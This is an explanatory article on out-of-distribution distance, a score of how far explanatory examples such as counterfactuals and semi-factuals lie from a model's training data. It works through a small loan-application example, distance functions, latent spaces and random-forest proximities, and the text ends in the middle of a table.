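# Out-of-distribution distance: how far explanatory examples lie from a model's training data

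## What are explanatory examples, and what does "out of distribution" mean?

Explanatory examples are cases that people look at to understand a machine-learning model or one of its predictions. They are used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable. Alternatives include lists of the inputs that weighed most in a decision. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, cites user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. Out-of-distribution distance is a score that measures how far an explanatory example lies from the nearest other case in the model's training data. Researchers use it mostly to check whether the example looks like something that could really occur.

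In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) describe three applicants to one bank. John has a credit score of 700, asks for $17,000 and gets it. Mark has a middling score of 550, asks for $20,000 and gets it too. Mary has a score of 300 and asks for $70,000, and the bank refuses. Suppose the bank decides with a model built from its old applications, which are the training data. Each old application has features, the recorded facts about the case, and a class, the outcome. Here the features are credit score and loan amount, though a real bank would add income, age, employment and more. The class is either loan granted or loan refused. A classifier is a model that takes the features of a new case and returns a class. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match most of the recorded outcomes.

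If loan applications have only two features, loan amount and credit score, each one can be plotted as a point on a graph. The classifier divides the graph into a region where it grants loans and a region where it refuses them, and the line between the two is the decision boundary. In Aryal and Keane's example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and could get a loan of up to $65,000 but would be refused $70,000, so the boundary at that score lies somewhere between those amounts. With thirty features, nobody can draw the graph, and the boundary may be a surface with many folds. People can't easily tell where that surface lies by inspecting a complex model, which is one reason to show them cases on either side of it.

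### Four kinds of example

A prototype is a case chosen because it is typical of a dataset or a class. John, with his decent score and modest sum, might be a prototype for the class of granted loans. A loan officer new to the bank who wants to know what an ordinary approved application looks like can read a handful of prototypes instead of the archive.

However, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes are rarely enough to convey complex data, and that people also need criticisms, cases that the prototypes represent poorly. Perhaps the bank once lent $400,000 to a surgeon who had just arrived from abroad and had hardly any credit history. John's case doesn't prepare the officer for that file, so an officer who asks what the typical cases fail to show ought to see it. Kim and colleagues built a method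 that picks both kinds of example, and in a pilot study its selections helped people understand the data.

Prototypes and criticisms describe a whole dataset or class, while counterfactuals and semi-factuals explain a single prediction. The query is the case whose prediction someone wants explained, which here is Mark's application.

A counterfactual is a case close to the query that the model puts in a different class. It shows what would have had to be different to change the outcome. For Mark, that is the same application with $70,000 written on it. More often, the person asking is an applicant the bank has turned down. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought counterfactuals into this field with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because his income was £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000.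 They wanted such statements to help applicants understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change for a better result next time. The bank can provide these statements without disclosing how its model works inside. Their ideal counterfactual makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, although they thought that several nearby alternatives would often serve the applicant better than the single nearest one.

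A semi-factual differs clearly from the query but keeps the same class. It shows how much could have been different without changing the result. For example, even if Mark had asked for $65,000, he would have got the loan. He learns that he could have borrowed more and that the sum mattered less than he supposed. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, report psychological experiments in which counterfactuals led people to see a stronger causal link between a choice and its outcome, while semi-factuals led them to see a weaker one. Mark's two examples are only $5,000 apart, but they would probably give him rather different ideas about what the bank cares about.

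*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that no formal definition of a semi-factual is universally accepted. Poché and colleagues define it as the farthest case for which the model makes the same prediction. Taken literally, that rule could present Mark with an applicant who has a perfect score and wants $1,000, which is nowhere near the boundary and tells him nothing he would not have guessed. Poché and colleagues therefore add closeness to the boundary as a desirable property. The 2026 paper by Aryal and Keane instead asks that one key feature differ as much as possible while the other features stay close to the query and the case remains plausible. Semi-factuals found by these rules need not lie equally far from the training data.

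### Retrieved and generated examples

A retrieved example is a real case from the data. The simplest retrieved counterfactual is the nearest unlike neighbour, the training case closest to the query that belongs to another class. Some authors define class by the recorded outcome and others by the model's prediction, and these differ wherever the model misclassifies a training case. If John, Mark and Mary were the bank's whole archive, Mark's nearest unlike neighbour would be Mary. She differs from him in both her score and the sum she wanted, so he cannot tell from her case which difference would have led the bank to refuse him. A larger archive helps, but perhaps not enough. Poché and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that good retrieved counterfactuals are hard to find, because the data are seldom dense enough to contain a case that is close to the query and differs from it in only a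 few features.

A generated example is one that an algorithm makes up, typically by altering the query's feature values and checking the model's output. Mark's $70,000 application is a generated example. Nobody filed it, but it isolates the effect of the loan amount, which Mary's application does not. Some methods combine the two approaches. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes one called NICE, which finds the nearest unlike neighbour and copies that neighbour's values into the query in various combinations until the class changes. For Mark, it could keep his score and copy Mary's loan amount of $70,000.

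Some made-up cases cannot occur in reality. The problem is hard to see when the only features are credit score and sum, since almost any score can go with almost any sum. If age and years in the present job are added, an algorithm may well produce a counterfactual in which a 24-year-old gets the loan by having spent fifteen years with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues suggested varying income together with career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possible world. The other remedy is to check the finished example. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, starts from the expectation that counterfactuals far from the distribution of the training data are unlikely to be plausible. It describes two main ways to test for this: estimating directly how well an example conforms to the data, and measuring its distance to nearby training cases.

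Retrieved examples need such a check too. Poché and colleagues prefer them partly because they are "plausible by definition", but this is true only in the sense that the case is on file. A file can contain a typing error, a fraud, or a real applicant, like the surgeon, whose circumstances will not recur. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) compared eight methods of finding semi-factuals on seven datasets, measuring plausibility by distance to the nearest training case. The methods that retrieve real cases did better on this measure than those that generate new ones. But Aryal and Keane also noted that one retrieval method, which looks for the most distant neighbour in the query's class, sometimes returned unstable outliers. If Mark hears that he could borrow $65,000 because one person with his score once did, it matters a good deal whether that person was an outlier.

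### The distribution and the training set

A distribution here is the process that produces cases. For the bank, it is everything that determines who applies, for how much and with what history, and how often each combination occurs. The training set is a finite sample of what that process has produced. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) points out that we can access the training distribution only through the dataset.

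In standard usage, a case is out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives this definition. Specialists don't use the term consistently, though, and Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022).

The standard sense of "out of distribution" fits explanatory examples badly. Under it, a retrieved example can never be out of distribution, because it comes from the training data, while a generated example always is, because it comes from an algorithm and not from the stream of applicants. A yes-or-no answer would therefore only restate how someone obtained the example, not how unusual it is. People want to know how likely a case like this is under the process that brings applicants to the bank, which is a matter of degree. Nobody has that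 distribution, so distance from the training set serves as a proxy, which can make a case seem more or less likely than it is.

A case may lie far from the training set and still be ordinary. In his lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes a training set with gaps where whole kinds of case are missing. If the bank's archive contains no farmers, a farmer's application may be far from everything on file, even though farmers apply every month. A distant case may also be rare but genuine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that an outlier can come from a sparse region of the same distribution, so it does not necessarily mean that the distribution has changed.

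The opposite failure is a case that lies close to the training set but does not belong. An application identical to Mark's except for one impossible entry may lie very near his. A whole population can also lie close without belonging. If a second bank's customers all have middling scores and ask for middling sums, they fall in the middle of the first bank's data, even though they come from a different process. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a similar example with two bell curves that have the same average, one much narrower than the other. New cases from the narrow curve tend to be more probable under the wide curve than the wide curve's own cases are.

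Li and colleagues found something similar with pictures. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs would stand out when distance was measured using the features the network had learned. The dogs overlapped heavily with the cats, because the training task didn't require features that tell the two apart. The distance measure scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the training classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

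Zhang and Wischik warn against confusing a lack of samples with a low probability density. The two can differ when there are many features. If applicants have a hundred independent features, each following a bell curve, the combination with the highest density is an applicant who is exactly average in all of them. But practically no real applicant comes near this point, because almost everyone is unusual in something. The point is also closer to the recorded applicants than they are to each other, typically at about seven tenths of the distance. A distance score would therefore rate the all-average applicant as safer than the bank's real customers, and would mislead anyone using it to judge whether such applicants ever occur.

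### Judging an example and judging a model

The score has two uses, which are often confused. One is to judge whether an example, such as Mark's $70,000 application or the surgeon's file, could occur and is fit to show to someone. The other is to judge a model, by treating a large distance as a warning that its prediction for that case may be wrong.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the reason for the warning, which is that a network is expected to do well on inputs similar to its training data and badly on others. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a model that learned one stretch of a wave-shaped curve and cannot predict the curve correctly beyond it. For the bank, the equivalent would be a request for $5 million when the largest loan on file is the surgeon's $400,000.

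Both uses appear in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* by Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024). They look for all four kinds of example in the data they used to train random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They introduce out-of-distribution distance as a measure of an example's plausibility, where lower is better except for criticisms. In their results for counterfactuals and semi-factuals, they interpret higher distances as indicating how sensitive the model is to changes in the features.

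These are different claims that need different evidence. If the archive is full of people with Mark's score who asked for about $66,000, another such application has a very small distance, but the classifier may still get it wrong because the application lies so near the boundary. An applicant with a perfect score who wants to borrow five dollars is far from every past application, yet the classifier will very likely get that one right. A distance computed from the features alone is also the same for a good classifier and a bad one, provided that the bank trained both on the same applications.

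## How is out-of-distribution distance defined and calculated?

Yampolsky and colleagues write out-of-distribution distance as a formula, in which e is the example, T is the training set and dist is a measure of distance:

out-of-distribution distance of e = minimum of dist(e, x) over all cases x in T

The formula works with any distance function. The simplest is straight-line distance, also called Euclidean or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature.

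Kenny and Keane had used the same minimum earlier, under the name NN-Dist, in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020). They generated counterfactuals for a neural network that classifies images, and measured the L2 distance from each one to the nearest training image. They measured it between the images' latent representations, the lists of numbers the network produces just before it chooses a class, rather than between their pixels. They noted that the field had no agreed benchmark for plausibility, although most researchers used some measure of closeness to the data. Aryal and Keane also used L2 distance in their 2024 comparison of semi-factual methods, but on tabular data.

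### Leaving the example out

Kenny and Keane generated their counterfactuals, so they could compare each one with the whole training set. But a retrieved example is itself a training case, and Yampolsky and colleagues' formula takes the minimum distance over all the training data. Read literally, the formula gives every retrieved example a distance of zero, because the nearest training case is the example itself. Every prototype, criticism, semi-factual and retrieved counterfactual then gets the same perfect score.

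Such a score would only confirm that the example is in the dataset. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) argues that its retrieved counterfactuals are always realistic because they come from the dataset, but datasets can contain errors.

The remedy is to remove the example from the training set before measuring. Neither Yampolsky and colleagues nor Aryal and Keane mention this step, but both report scores above zero for retrieved examples, so their calculations must have excluded the example in some way. For Yampolsky and colleagues, this may have happened automatically. They derive distances from a kind of random-forest proximity, a similarity based on how often a forest's trees put two cases in the same leaf. Their formula gives a case no similarity to itself, so its distance from itself is the largest possible and doesn't affect the minimum. They also used L2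 distance, which requires removing the example deliberately.

Mathematicians who study these distances exclude the point itself by definition. Penrose and Yukich (2009), in *Laws of large numbers and nearest neighbor distances*, measure from each point to its nearest neighbour among the other points in the set. This exclusion also makes retrieved and generated examples comparable. For points scattered over a closed surface, *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds* notes that the expected distance from an arbitrary point to the nearest of N sites equals the expected distance from a site to its nearest neighbour among N + 1 sites. Similarly, comparing a real application with the 1,000 others on file and an invented one with 1,000 real ones gives neither an advantage.

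Removing a record from the training data leaves any identical records in place. If two records have the same credit score and requested loan amount, each still has a distance of zero after it is removed, because the other remains. That seems fair if the records belong to two people, since the combination evidently recurs, but it's misleading if a clerk entered one application twice.

### An example with eight applications

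Suppose a bank has eight old applications on file, four refused (R1 to R4) and four approved (A1 to A4). To put both features on one scale, we measure the credit score in steps of 50 points above 300 and the loan amount in steps of $10,000 above $10,000. An applicant with a score of 450 who wants $10,000 is then at (3, 0). The table gives the L2 distance from each application to its nearest neighbour, excluding itself.

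| Application | Position | Nearest other case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | (0, 0) | R2 and R3 | 1 |
| R2 | (1, 0) | R1 | 1 |
| R3 | (0, 1) | R1 | 1 |
| R4 | (3, 0) | R2 | 2 |
| A1 | (6, 0) | A2 and A3 | 1 |
| A2 | (7, 0) | A1 | 1 |
| A3 | (6, 1) | A1 | 1 |
| A4 | (6, 5) | A3 | 4 |

One way to choose prototypes, which Yampolsky and colleagues also use, is to take the medoid of each class, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. For the refused applications this is R2, whose distances add up to 4.4, compared with 5 for R1. For the approved ones it is A3, with 6.4 compared with 7 for A1. Both prototypes score 1. The application they represent worst is A4, a $60,000 loan to someone with a credit score of 600, so it is the obvious criticism. It scores 4.

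Now let A1 be the query. Its nearest unlike neighbour is R4, which scores 2. For the semi-factual, Yampolsky and colleagues take the farthest case with the same label as the query, and for A1 this is A4 again. The same application therefore serves as both criticism and semi-factual, with a score of 4 either way. (Their printed formula for the counterfactual also requires the same label, but this must be a slip, because their text asks for a different one.)

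A counterfactual's distance from the query doesn't determine its distance from the data. If R1 is the query, the nearest unlike neighbour is A1, six steps away. A1 has two close neighbours, so it scores only 1, the same as the prototypes. R4 is much closer to its query but has a higher score.

Generating a counterfactual requires a classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each new application the outcome of the nearest case on file. If A1's credit score falls while the loan stays the same, the outcome changes at 525, halfway between A1 and R4. An algorithm looking for a small change might therefore return a credit score of 520, at the point (4.4, 0). This point is 1.6 from A1 and 1.4 from R4, so its out-of-distribution distance is 1.4. The bank has never seen an application in this gap, but the invented one still has a smaller distance than the real applications R4 and A4. If the examples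 were kept in the data when their distances were measured, all eight real applications would have a distance of 0 and the invented one would have the largest.

### Other versions of the score

The basic score depends on a single neighbour, so one new data point can change it sharply. Suppose one more applicant with a score of 600 borrows $65,000, at the point (6, 5.5). A4's basic score drops from 4 to 0.5, even though two such loans are almost as unusual as one. The average distance to the three nearest neighbours is steadier, dropping only from 4.7 to 3.2.

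*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses such an average, taken over the five nearest training cases. It scales the numerical features to run from −1 to 1, then adds up the absolute differences between features rather than the squared ones. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the same kind of average but leaves the number of neighbours open. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of a stray one, but it also makes members of small, genuine groups seem farther from the training data. If the bank has only ever had four farmers, each has only three others as possible neighbours, so at least two of the five nearest must come from outside the group.

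*Unifying VXAI* collected metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. One group, "input similarity", covers tests of whether a counterfactual fits the training data and cites eleven publications. The review places it under plausibility, among the metrics that can be calculated without querying the model. It excludes what earlier frameworks call novelty, whether a case lies inside or outside the training distribution, because novelty may help in assessing the model but isn't a quality of the explanation. Including input similarity but excluding novelty is consistent if novelty concerns the query and input similarity concerns the example shown to explain it.

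The main variants differ in their reference set, according to the online version of the review from DFKI, a German research centre. Some researchers measure the distance to the nearest neighbours in all the training data, while others use only cases with the same class as the counterfactual or as the query.

To see why the class matters, suppose that the bank's classifier approves everyone with a credit score above 475. R4 has 450, so a generated counterfactual for R4 could have 480, at the point (3.6, 0). Its basic score is an excellent 0.6, but only because the algorithm changed so little. The nearest case is R4 itself, which the bank refused. Whenever the query is in the training set, a generated example can't score more than its distance from the query. The nearest approved application is A1, at a distance of 2.4, which is the better score for judging whether approved applications ever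 look like this counterfactual.

A stricter version also drops the cases that the model gets wrong. If the classifier approves everyone above 425, it wrongly approves R4, and a method that relies on the model's predictions could offer R4 to R1 as an example of a successful application. R4's basic score is 2, because R2 is nearby, but R2 is a refusal. R4's stricter score is 3, the distance to A1, which is the nearest application that the bank approved and the model classifies correctly. This version helps catch counterfactuals that depend on a mistake by the model. Retraining the model can change the score, even if the example and the data stay the same.

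Some researchers average over much more of a class. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, report an "implausibility" that is the mean distance from the counterfactual to all training cases of its class. This works reasonably well when the class forms one compact cloud, but it can fail when the class is split into separate groups. If a class consists of two tight groups of equal size, ten units apart, a member of either group is close to half the class and ten units from the other half, so its mean distance is about 5. A point midway between the groups, where there are no cases, is five units from every case, so its mean distance is also about 5. *CONFEX* (2025), which introduces a method for generating counterfactuals, averages over only the closest 10% of cases in the target class. In the two-group example, this gives members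 a distance near zero and leaves the midpoint at about 5.

DFKI also distinguishes raw distances from normalised ones. One normalisation divides the raw distance by the average distance between random pairs of cases in the dataset. For the eight applications this average is 4.34, so A4's score of 4 becomes 0.92 and R4's score of 2 becomes 0.46. The division cancels the units and leaves the order unchanged.

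Another normalisation divides the raw score by the distance between the query and its counterfactual, which can reverse the ranking. For the query A1, the retrieved counterfactual R4 has a raw score of 2 and lies 3 from the query, which gives 0.67. The generated counterfactual at (4.4, 0) has a raw score of 1.4 and lies 1.6 from the query, which gives 0.88. The generated example has the better raw score but the worse ratio because it is closer to the query. Most researchers consider that closeness a virtue in a counterfactual, so this ratio should be interpreted with some care. A1, offered as a counterfactual to R1, gets a ratio of only 0.17, largely because it is so far from R1.

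### What the distance estimates

The distance from an example to its nearest training case roughly measures how densely the training data fill the space around that example. *Criticality of the Exponential Rate of Decay* describes how the largest nearest-neighbour distance in a sample depends on the lowest density, because points are sparsest there.

A short calculation gives the general relation. Let n be the number of training cases and d the number of features. Let f(x) be the probability density at the example's position x, meaning the share of cases per unit of volume around that point. Draw a ball of radius r around x. With two features the ball is a circle with area πr², and in general its volume is ωr^d, where ω is a constant that depends only on d. If the density hardly changes within the ball, a random case falls inside it with probability f(x)ωr^d. The ball therefore contains n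 f(x)ωr^d training cases on average, and the nearest one should appear at about the radius where this number reaches 1. Solving for r gives:

typical distance ≈ (ω n f(x))^(−1/d)

The exact average distance is the integral, over all radii r, of the probability that the ball of radius r is empty, which is about exp(−n f(x)ωr^d). It differs from the earlier estimate only by a constant factor between 0.88 and 1. With two features, the average distance is 0.5/√(n f(x)). If there are about 100 applications per unit of area around an example, the nearest is typically 0.05 away.

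Penrose and Yukich prove a version of this for whole samples. If the data fill a bounded region and the density there has a positive minimum and a finite maximum, the average nearest-neighbour distance multiplied by n^(1/d) converges to a constant as n grows. They also show that for data with very heavy tails, the average rescaled distance can grow without limit. An average score is therefore probably unreliable for a bank that makes mostly small loans and occasionally an enormous one.

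The distance thus reflects density, but the exponent −1/d weakens this relationship as features are added. If applications are 100 times as sparse around one example as around another, the first example's expected distance is 100^(1/d) times the second's. The second column of this table gives that ratio for three numbers of features. The last row corresponds to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each.

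| Number of features | Ratio of distances for a hundredfold density gap | Distance from the centre of a ball to the nearest of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3% of the radius |
| 20 | 1.26 | 69% of the radius |
| 784 | 1.006 | 99% of the radius |

The last column is for 1,000 cases scattered evenly through a ball. *Distance Distributions in Finite Uniformly Random Networks* (2008) derives the formula for this and notes that, as the number of dimensions grows, all the cases seem to lie at the same maximum distance from the centre.

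A ratio of 1.006 may still be informative, because the random variation in the distances shrinks along with the difference between them. If the assumptions of the calculation hold, the example in the sparser region gets the larger distance 100 times out of 101, regardless of the number of features. The score may therefore rank examples correctly even when their values differ only in the third decimal place.

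The calculation assumes that the density hardly changes between the example and its nearest neighbour, which becomes less believable as features are added. The assumption is often reasonable with two features, because the neighbour is close, but with twenty the ball has to cover much of the data before it contains anything, and the density is unlikely to be the same throughout. A difference of 0.6% is also so small that a minor change in feature scaling could remove it.

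### Comparing scores

The formula also shows why a score of 2 on one dataset can't be compared with a 2 on another. One reason is that distances shrink as the number of cases grows. With two features, a bank with a hundred times as many applications as another will find distances a tenth as large, although its applicants may be no more typical. With twenty features, halving the distances takes about a million times as much data. Averaging over the closest 10% of a class largely avoids this dependence on size, because the number of neighbours grows with the class, so the average settles at a fixed value.

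The score also depends on how many neighbours it averages over. *Statistical properties of the gravitational force through ordering statistics* (2022) gives a formula for the average distance to each successive neighbour among randomly scattered particles. By that formula, when cases have two features, the mean distance to the five nearest is about 1.8 times the distance to the nearest one, but with twenty features it is only 1.07 times, so no single factor converts one score into the other.

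Differences in features and scaling add to the problem. Duell and Fan report that their method has a mean implausibility of 8.5 on German credit records and 28.2 on MNIST, using the same kind of model. Lower values are meant to be better, but this doesn't mean that the credit counterfactuals are three times as plausible as the digits. The same method scores 4.5 on chest X-rays, which are also images. Their comparisons between methods on one dataset are more informative because the scores refer to the same images. On MNIST, two rival methods score 31.2 and 35.8, compared with 28.2 for theirs.

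*Unifying VXAI* notes that few of the metrics it reviews have clear thresholds for a good explanation, and no universal threshold for this distance seems possible. But one can compare an example's score with those of the real cases in the same dataset. The generated application at (4.4, 0) scores 1.4, which is higher than six of the eight real applications and lower than the other two. This ranking doesn't depend on the units. It also accounts for the size of the dataset and the number of features, because these affect the real cases in much the same way. The ranking is more informative than the score alone, although eight applications are too few to draw a conclusion from.

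The number of columns in a table may also overstate d. If a bank records both monthly and annual income, the second figure adds no information, so the applications vary in one fewer way than the table suggests. Images are a stronger case, because nearly all arrangements of 784 pixels look like noise rather than digits. If handwritten digits varied in only ten independent ways, a hundredfold gap in density would change the distance by a factor of 1.58 instead of 1.006. The exponent in the formula depends on the number of independent ways the data vary, called the effective dimension, which usually has to be estimated. Penrose and Yukich's theorems assume that the data have a density in the full space, and Penrose and Yukich warn that the scaling may take much stranger forms if they don't.

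A low effective dimension makes it easier to detect generated examples that break the pattern. As the bank collects more applications, the distances between neighbouring real ones shrink towards zero, but an invented applicant whose monthly income isn't a twelfth of the annual figure always stays at least a certain distance from them. That distance may be too small to stand out from the ordinary gaps between real applicants when the bank has a few hundred applications, but many times larger than those gaps when it has a million.

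## How does the choice of distance function change the result?

The distances between the eight applications in the last section depend on counting 50 points of credit score and $10,000 of loan as one step each. Other step sizes would have been just as reasonable, and they give different distances, different nearest neighbours and sometimes a different order.

### Raw features

Suppose an algorithm invents a loan application at the point (3, 4), which represents a credit score of 450 and a request for $50,000. The nearest case on file is A4, an approved application at (6, 5), 3.2 away. If one unit on the loan axis represents $20,000 instead of $10,000, the invented application moves to (3, 2) and A4 to (6, 2.5), while R4, a refused application, stays at (3, 0). R4 is then the nearest case, at a distance of 2.

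Rescaling can also reverse the order of the scores. A4 scored 4 and R4 scored 2, but with steps of $40,000, A4 scores only 1, so R4 becomes the most isolated application on file. Ranking an example among the real cases therefore corrects for a change of unit that applies to the whole distance, but not for rescaling one feature. If the bank enters unscaled dollars and points, a $10,000 difference in loan amount counts 200 times as much as a 50-point difference in credit score.

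The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalized Proximity Forest*, did this before measuring Euclidean distances between penguins. Standardising the eight applications gives A4 a score of 2.5 and R4 a score of 0.7. But the standard deviation depends heavily on extreme cases. Without A4, the standard deviation of the loans falls from about $16,000 to $4,500, so every remaining difference in loan amount counts more than three times as much.

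The median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median, is less sensitive to extremes. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) lists absolute differences divided by this deviation among the common distances for counterfactuals. However, five of the eight applicants asked for exactly $10,000, so the median absolute deviation of the loan amounts is zero and can't be used as a divisor.

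Irrelevant columns make isolated cases stand out less. Suppose the bank adds eight columns that have nothing to do with credit, such as the day of the month, and scales each to a variance of 1. The squared difference between two unrelated values then averages 2, so the eight columns add about 16 to the squared distance between any two applicants. The distance from A1 to its neighbour grows from 1 to about √17, or 4.1, and the distance from A4 to its neighbour grows from 4 to about √32, or 5.7. A4 is now about 1.4 times as isolated as A1, down from four times.

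Yampolsky and colleagues also point out that Euclidean distance handles categorical variables badly. If the bank codes the purpose of a loan as 1 for a car, 2 for a house and 3 for education, education is twice as far from a car as a house is. One-hot encoding, which Yampolsky and colleagues used for investment funds, avoids this by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones, so any two different purposes are √2 apart. But this arbitrarily makes a change of purpose count as much as a 71-point difference in credit score.

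Scaling each feature separately ignores correlations between features, such as age and years in the present job. Mahalanobis distance accounts for them by using the covariance of the data instead of separate standard deviations. Suppose both features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant who is one unit older than another and has one more unit of time in the job is 1.4 away in Euclidean distance, and so is an applicant who is one unit younger with one more unit of time in the job. The Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 for the older applicant and 4.5 for the younger one. The younger applicant is farther away because being younger with more time in the job is an unusual combination, which is the kind of difference a plausibility score ought to pick up.

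The distance function also matters earlier, when an algorithm searches for a counterfactual. Williams and colleagues studied a common search method, which balances achieving the desired prediction against staying close to the query in Euclidean distance. They showed that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, the resulting counterfactuals can all lie where the data have almost no probability. Their alternative treats the query and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same data distribution. Without requirements on the prediction or closeness to the query, their method returns ordinary cases, while the common method allows any point.

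### Distance in a latent space

Pixels make poor features for measuring distance, because shifting a handwritten 7 slightly to the right changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same. A network that classifies digits well tends to give both images similar latent representations, which is a good reason to measure distance in latent space, as Kenny and Keane did.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives some evidence that the result depends on the space in which examples are compared. Earlier researchers had found that density estimates are often higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The paper attributes this to estimating density in pixel space. Its own method uses latent representations instead, and detected unfamiliar images as well as the best existing methods. The paper also warns that the choice of space can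 fundamentally change the shape of the distribution, so an example may be isolated in one space and ordinary in another.

The drawback is that a network can discard information it doesn't need for its task. Suppose the bank's network reduces each application to one number, the credit steps minus 0.4 times the loan steps, and approves anything above 3.5. This rule gets all eight applications right. A4 has the value 6 − 2 = 4. Someone with a credit score of 850 who wants $185,000 is at (11, 17.5) and has the same value, 11 − 7 = 4. The latent distance between the two is therefore zero, although their distance in the original features is 13.5 and nobody on file borrowed more than $60,000.

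Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that both kinds of input must then be the same distance from the class centres, so no threshold on those distances can separate them. In the paper's experiment, regularising the feature space, which restricts how the network may map inputs, removed the overlap.

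People can also produce such inputs on purpose. A model metamer is an input that differs from a reference image but causes the same activation at a chosen layer (*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, 2025). *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises an experiment by Feather and colleagues with more than a dozen vision networks. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. A picture of noise can therefore be at almost zero latent distance from a training image. In the ensemble paper, metamers matched to several networks at once could look natural, which suggests that measuring distance in several latent spaces would catch some of these failures.

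A milder version of the problem affects real cases. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the features of deep classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which the variation within each class vanishes. As this happens, a typical 7 and a very strange 7 move to nearly the same point, so their distances do little to distinguish the criticism from the typical example. Further training can also shrink the distances even when the data stays the same.

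Li and colleagues measured how much information a latent space has lost by training a linear classifier on the latent features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. They treat the classifier's remaining errors as unavoidable for any method using those features, although strictly the limit applies only to linear methods. They also found that the features that reveal one kind of foreign image differ from those that reveal another, so a general-purpose distance can't be weighted in advance toward the right ones.

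### Three random-forest proximities

A decision tree sorts cases by applying tests, such as whether the credit score is above 525, until each case reaches a leaf. A random forest has many trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the dataset and has the same number of cases. Some cases appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. The cases in a tree's sample are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag. For classification, the forest takes a majority vote of its trees.

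Two cases in the same leaf gave the same answers to every question on the way there. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, used this to define a similarity:

original proximity of i and j = (trees in which i and j share a leaf) / (all trees)

The corresponding distance, for this and the other proximities, is:

distance = 1 − proximity

A distance based on decision trees solves several problems with raw features. A split at $40,000 separates the same loans whether the amounts are in dollars, thousands of dollars or logarithms. A tree also gains little from splitting on the day of the month, so that column has little effect on the distance.

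However, *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) explains that the original proximity exaggerates the separation between classes. Classification trees usually grow until every leaf contains in-bag cases of only one class, so two in-bag cases from different classes can't share a leaf. Any two cases are both in-bag in about 40% of the trees. If their classes differ, their proximity therefore can't exceed about 0.6, so a nearest unlike neighbour is at least about 0.4 from its query, even if the two applications are almost identical.

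The out-of-bag version uses only trees that trained on neither case:

out-of-bag proximity of i and j = (trees in which both are out-of-bag and share a leaf) / (trees in which both are out-of-bag)

Using only the trees in which both cases are out-of-bag removes the artificial separation but discards most of the forest. Only about 13.5% of trees qualify, or 68 of the 500 that the R package randomForest grows by default. The estimated distances are therefore noisier, and the smallest of many noisy distances tends to be too low. Rhodes and colleagues note that this package uses the out-of-bag version and that some researchers may have used it without realising.

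Their own version is RF-GAP, short for random forest geometry- and accuracy-preserving proximities. It treats the two cases differently:

RF-GAP proximity of i to j = average of (copies of j in i's leaf) / (all in-bag copies in i's leaf), over the trees in which i is out-of-bag

Copies matter because a bootstrap sample can contain a case several times. If j is out-of-bag, it has no copies and contributes zero for that tree. Suppose a forest of five trees, trained on the eight applications, treats A4 and A3 as follows:

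| Tree | A4 | A3 | Same leaf? | A3's share of the in-bag copies in A4's leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in-bag | in-bag | yes | not used |
| 2 | in-bag | out-of-bag | no | not used |
| 3 | out-of-bag | in-bag | yes | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | out-of-bag | in-bag | yes | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | out-of-bag | out-of-bag | yes | 0 |

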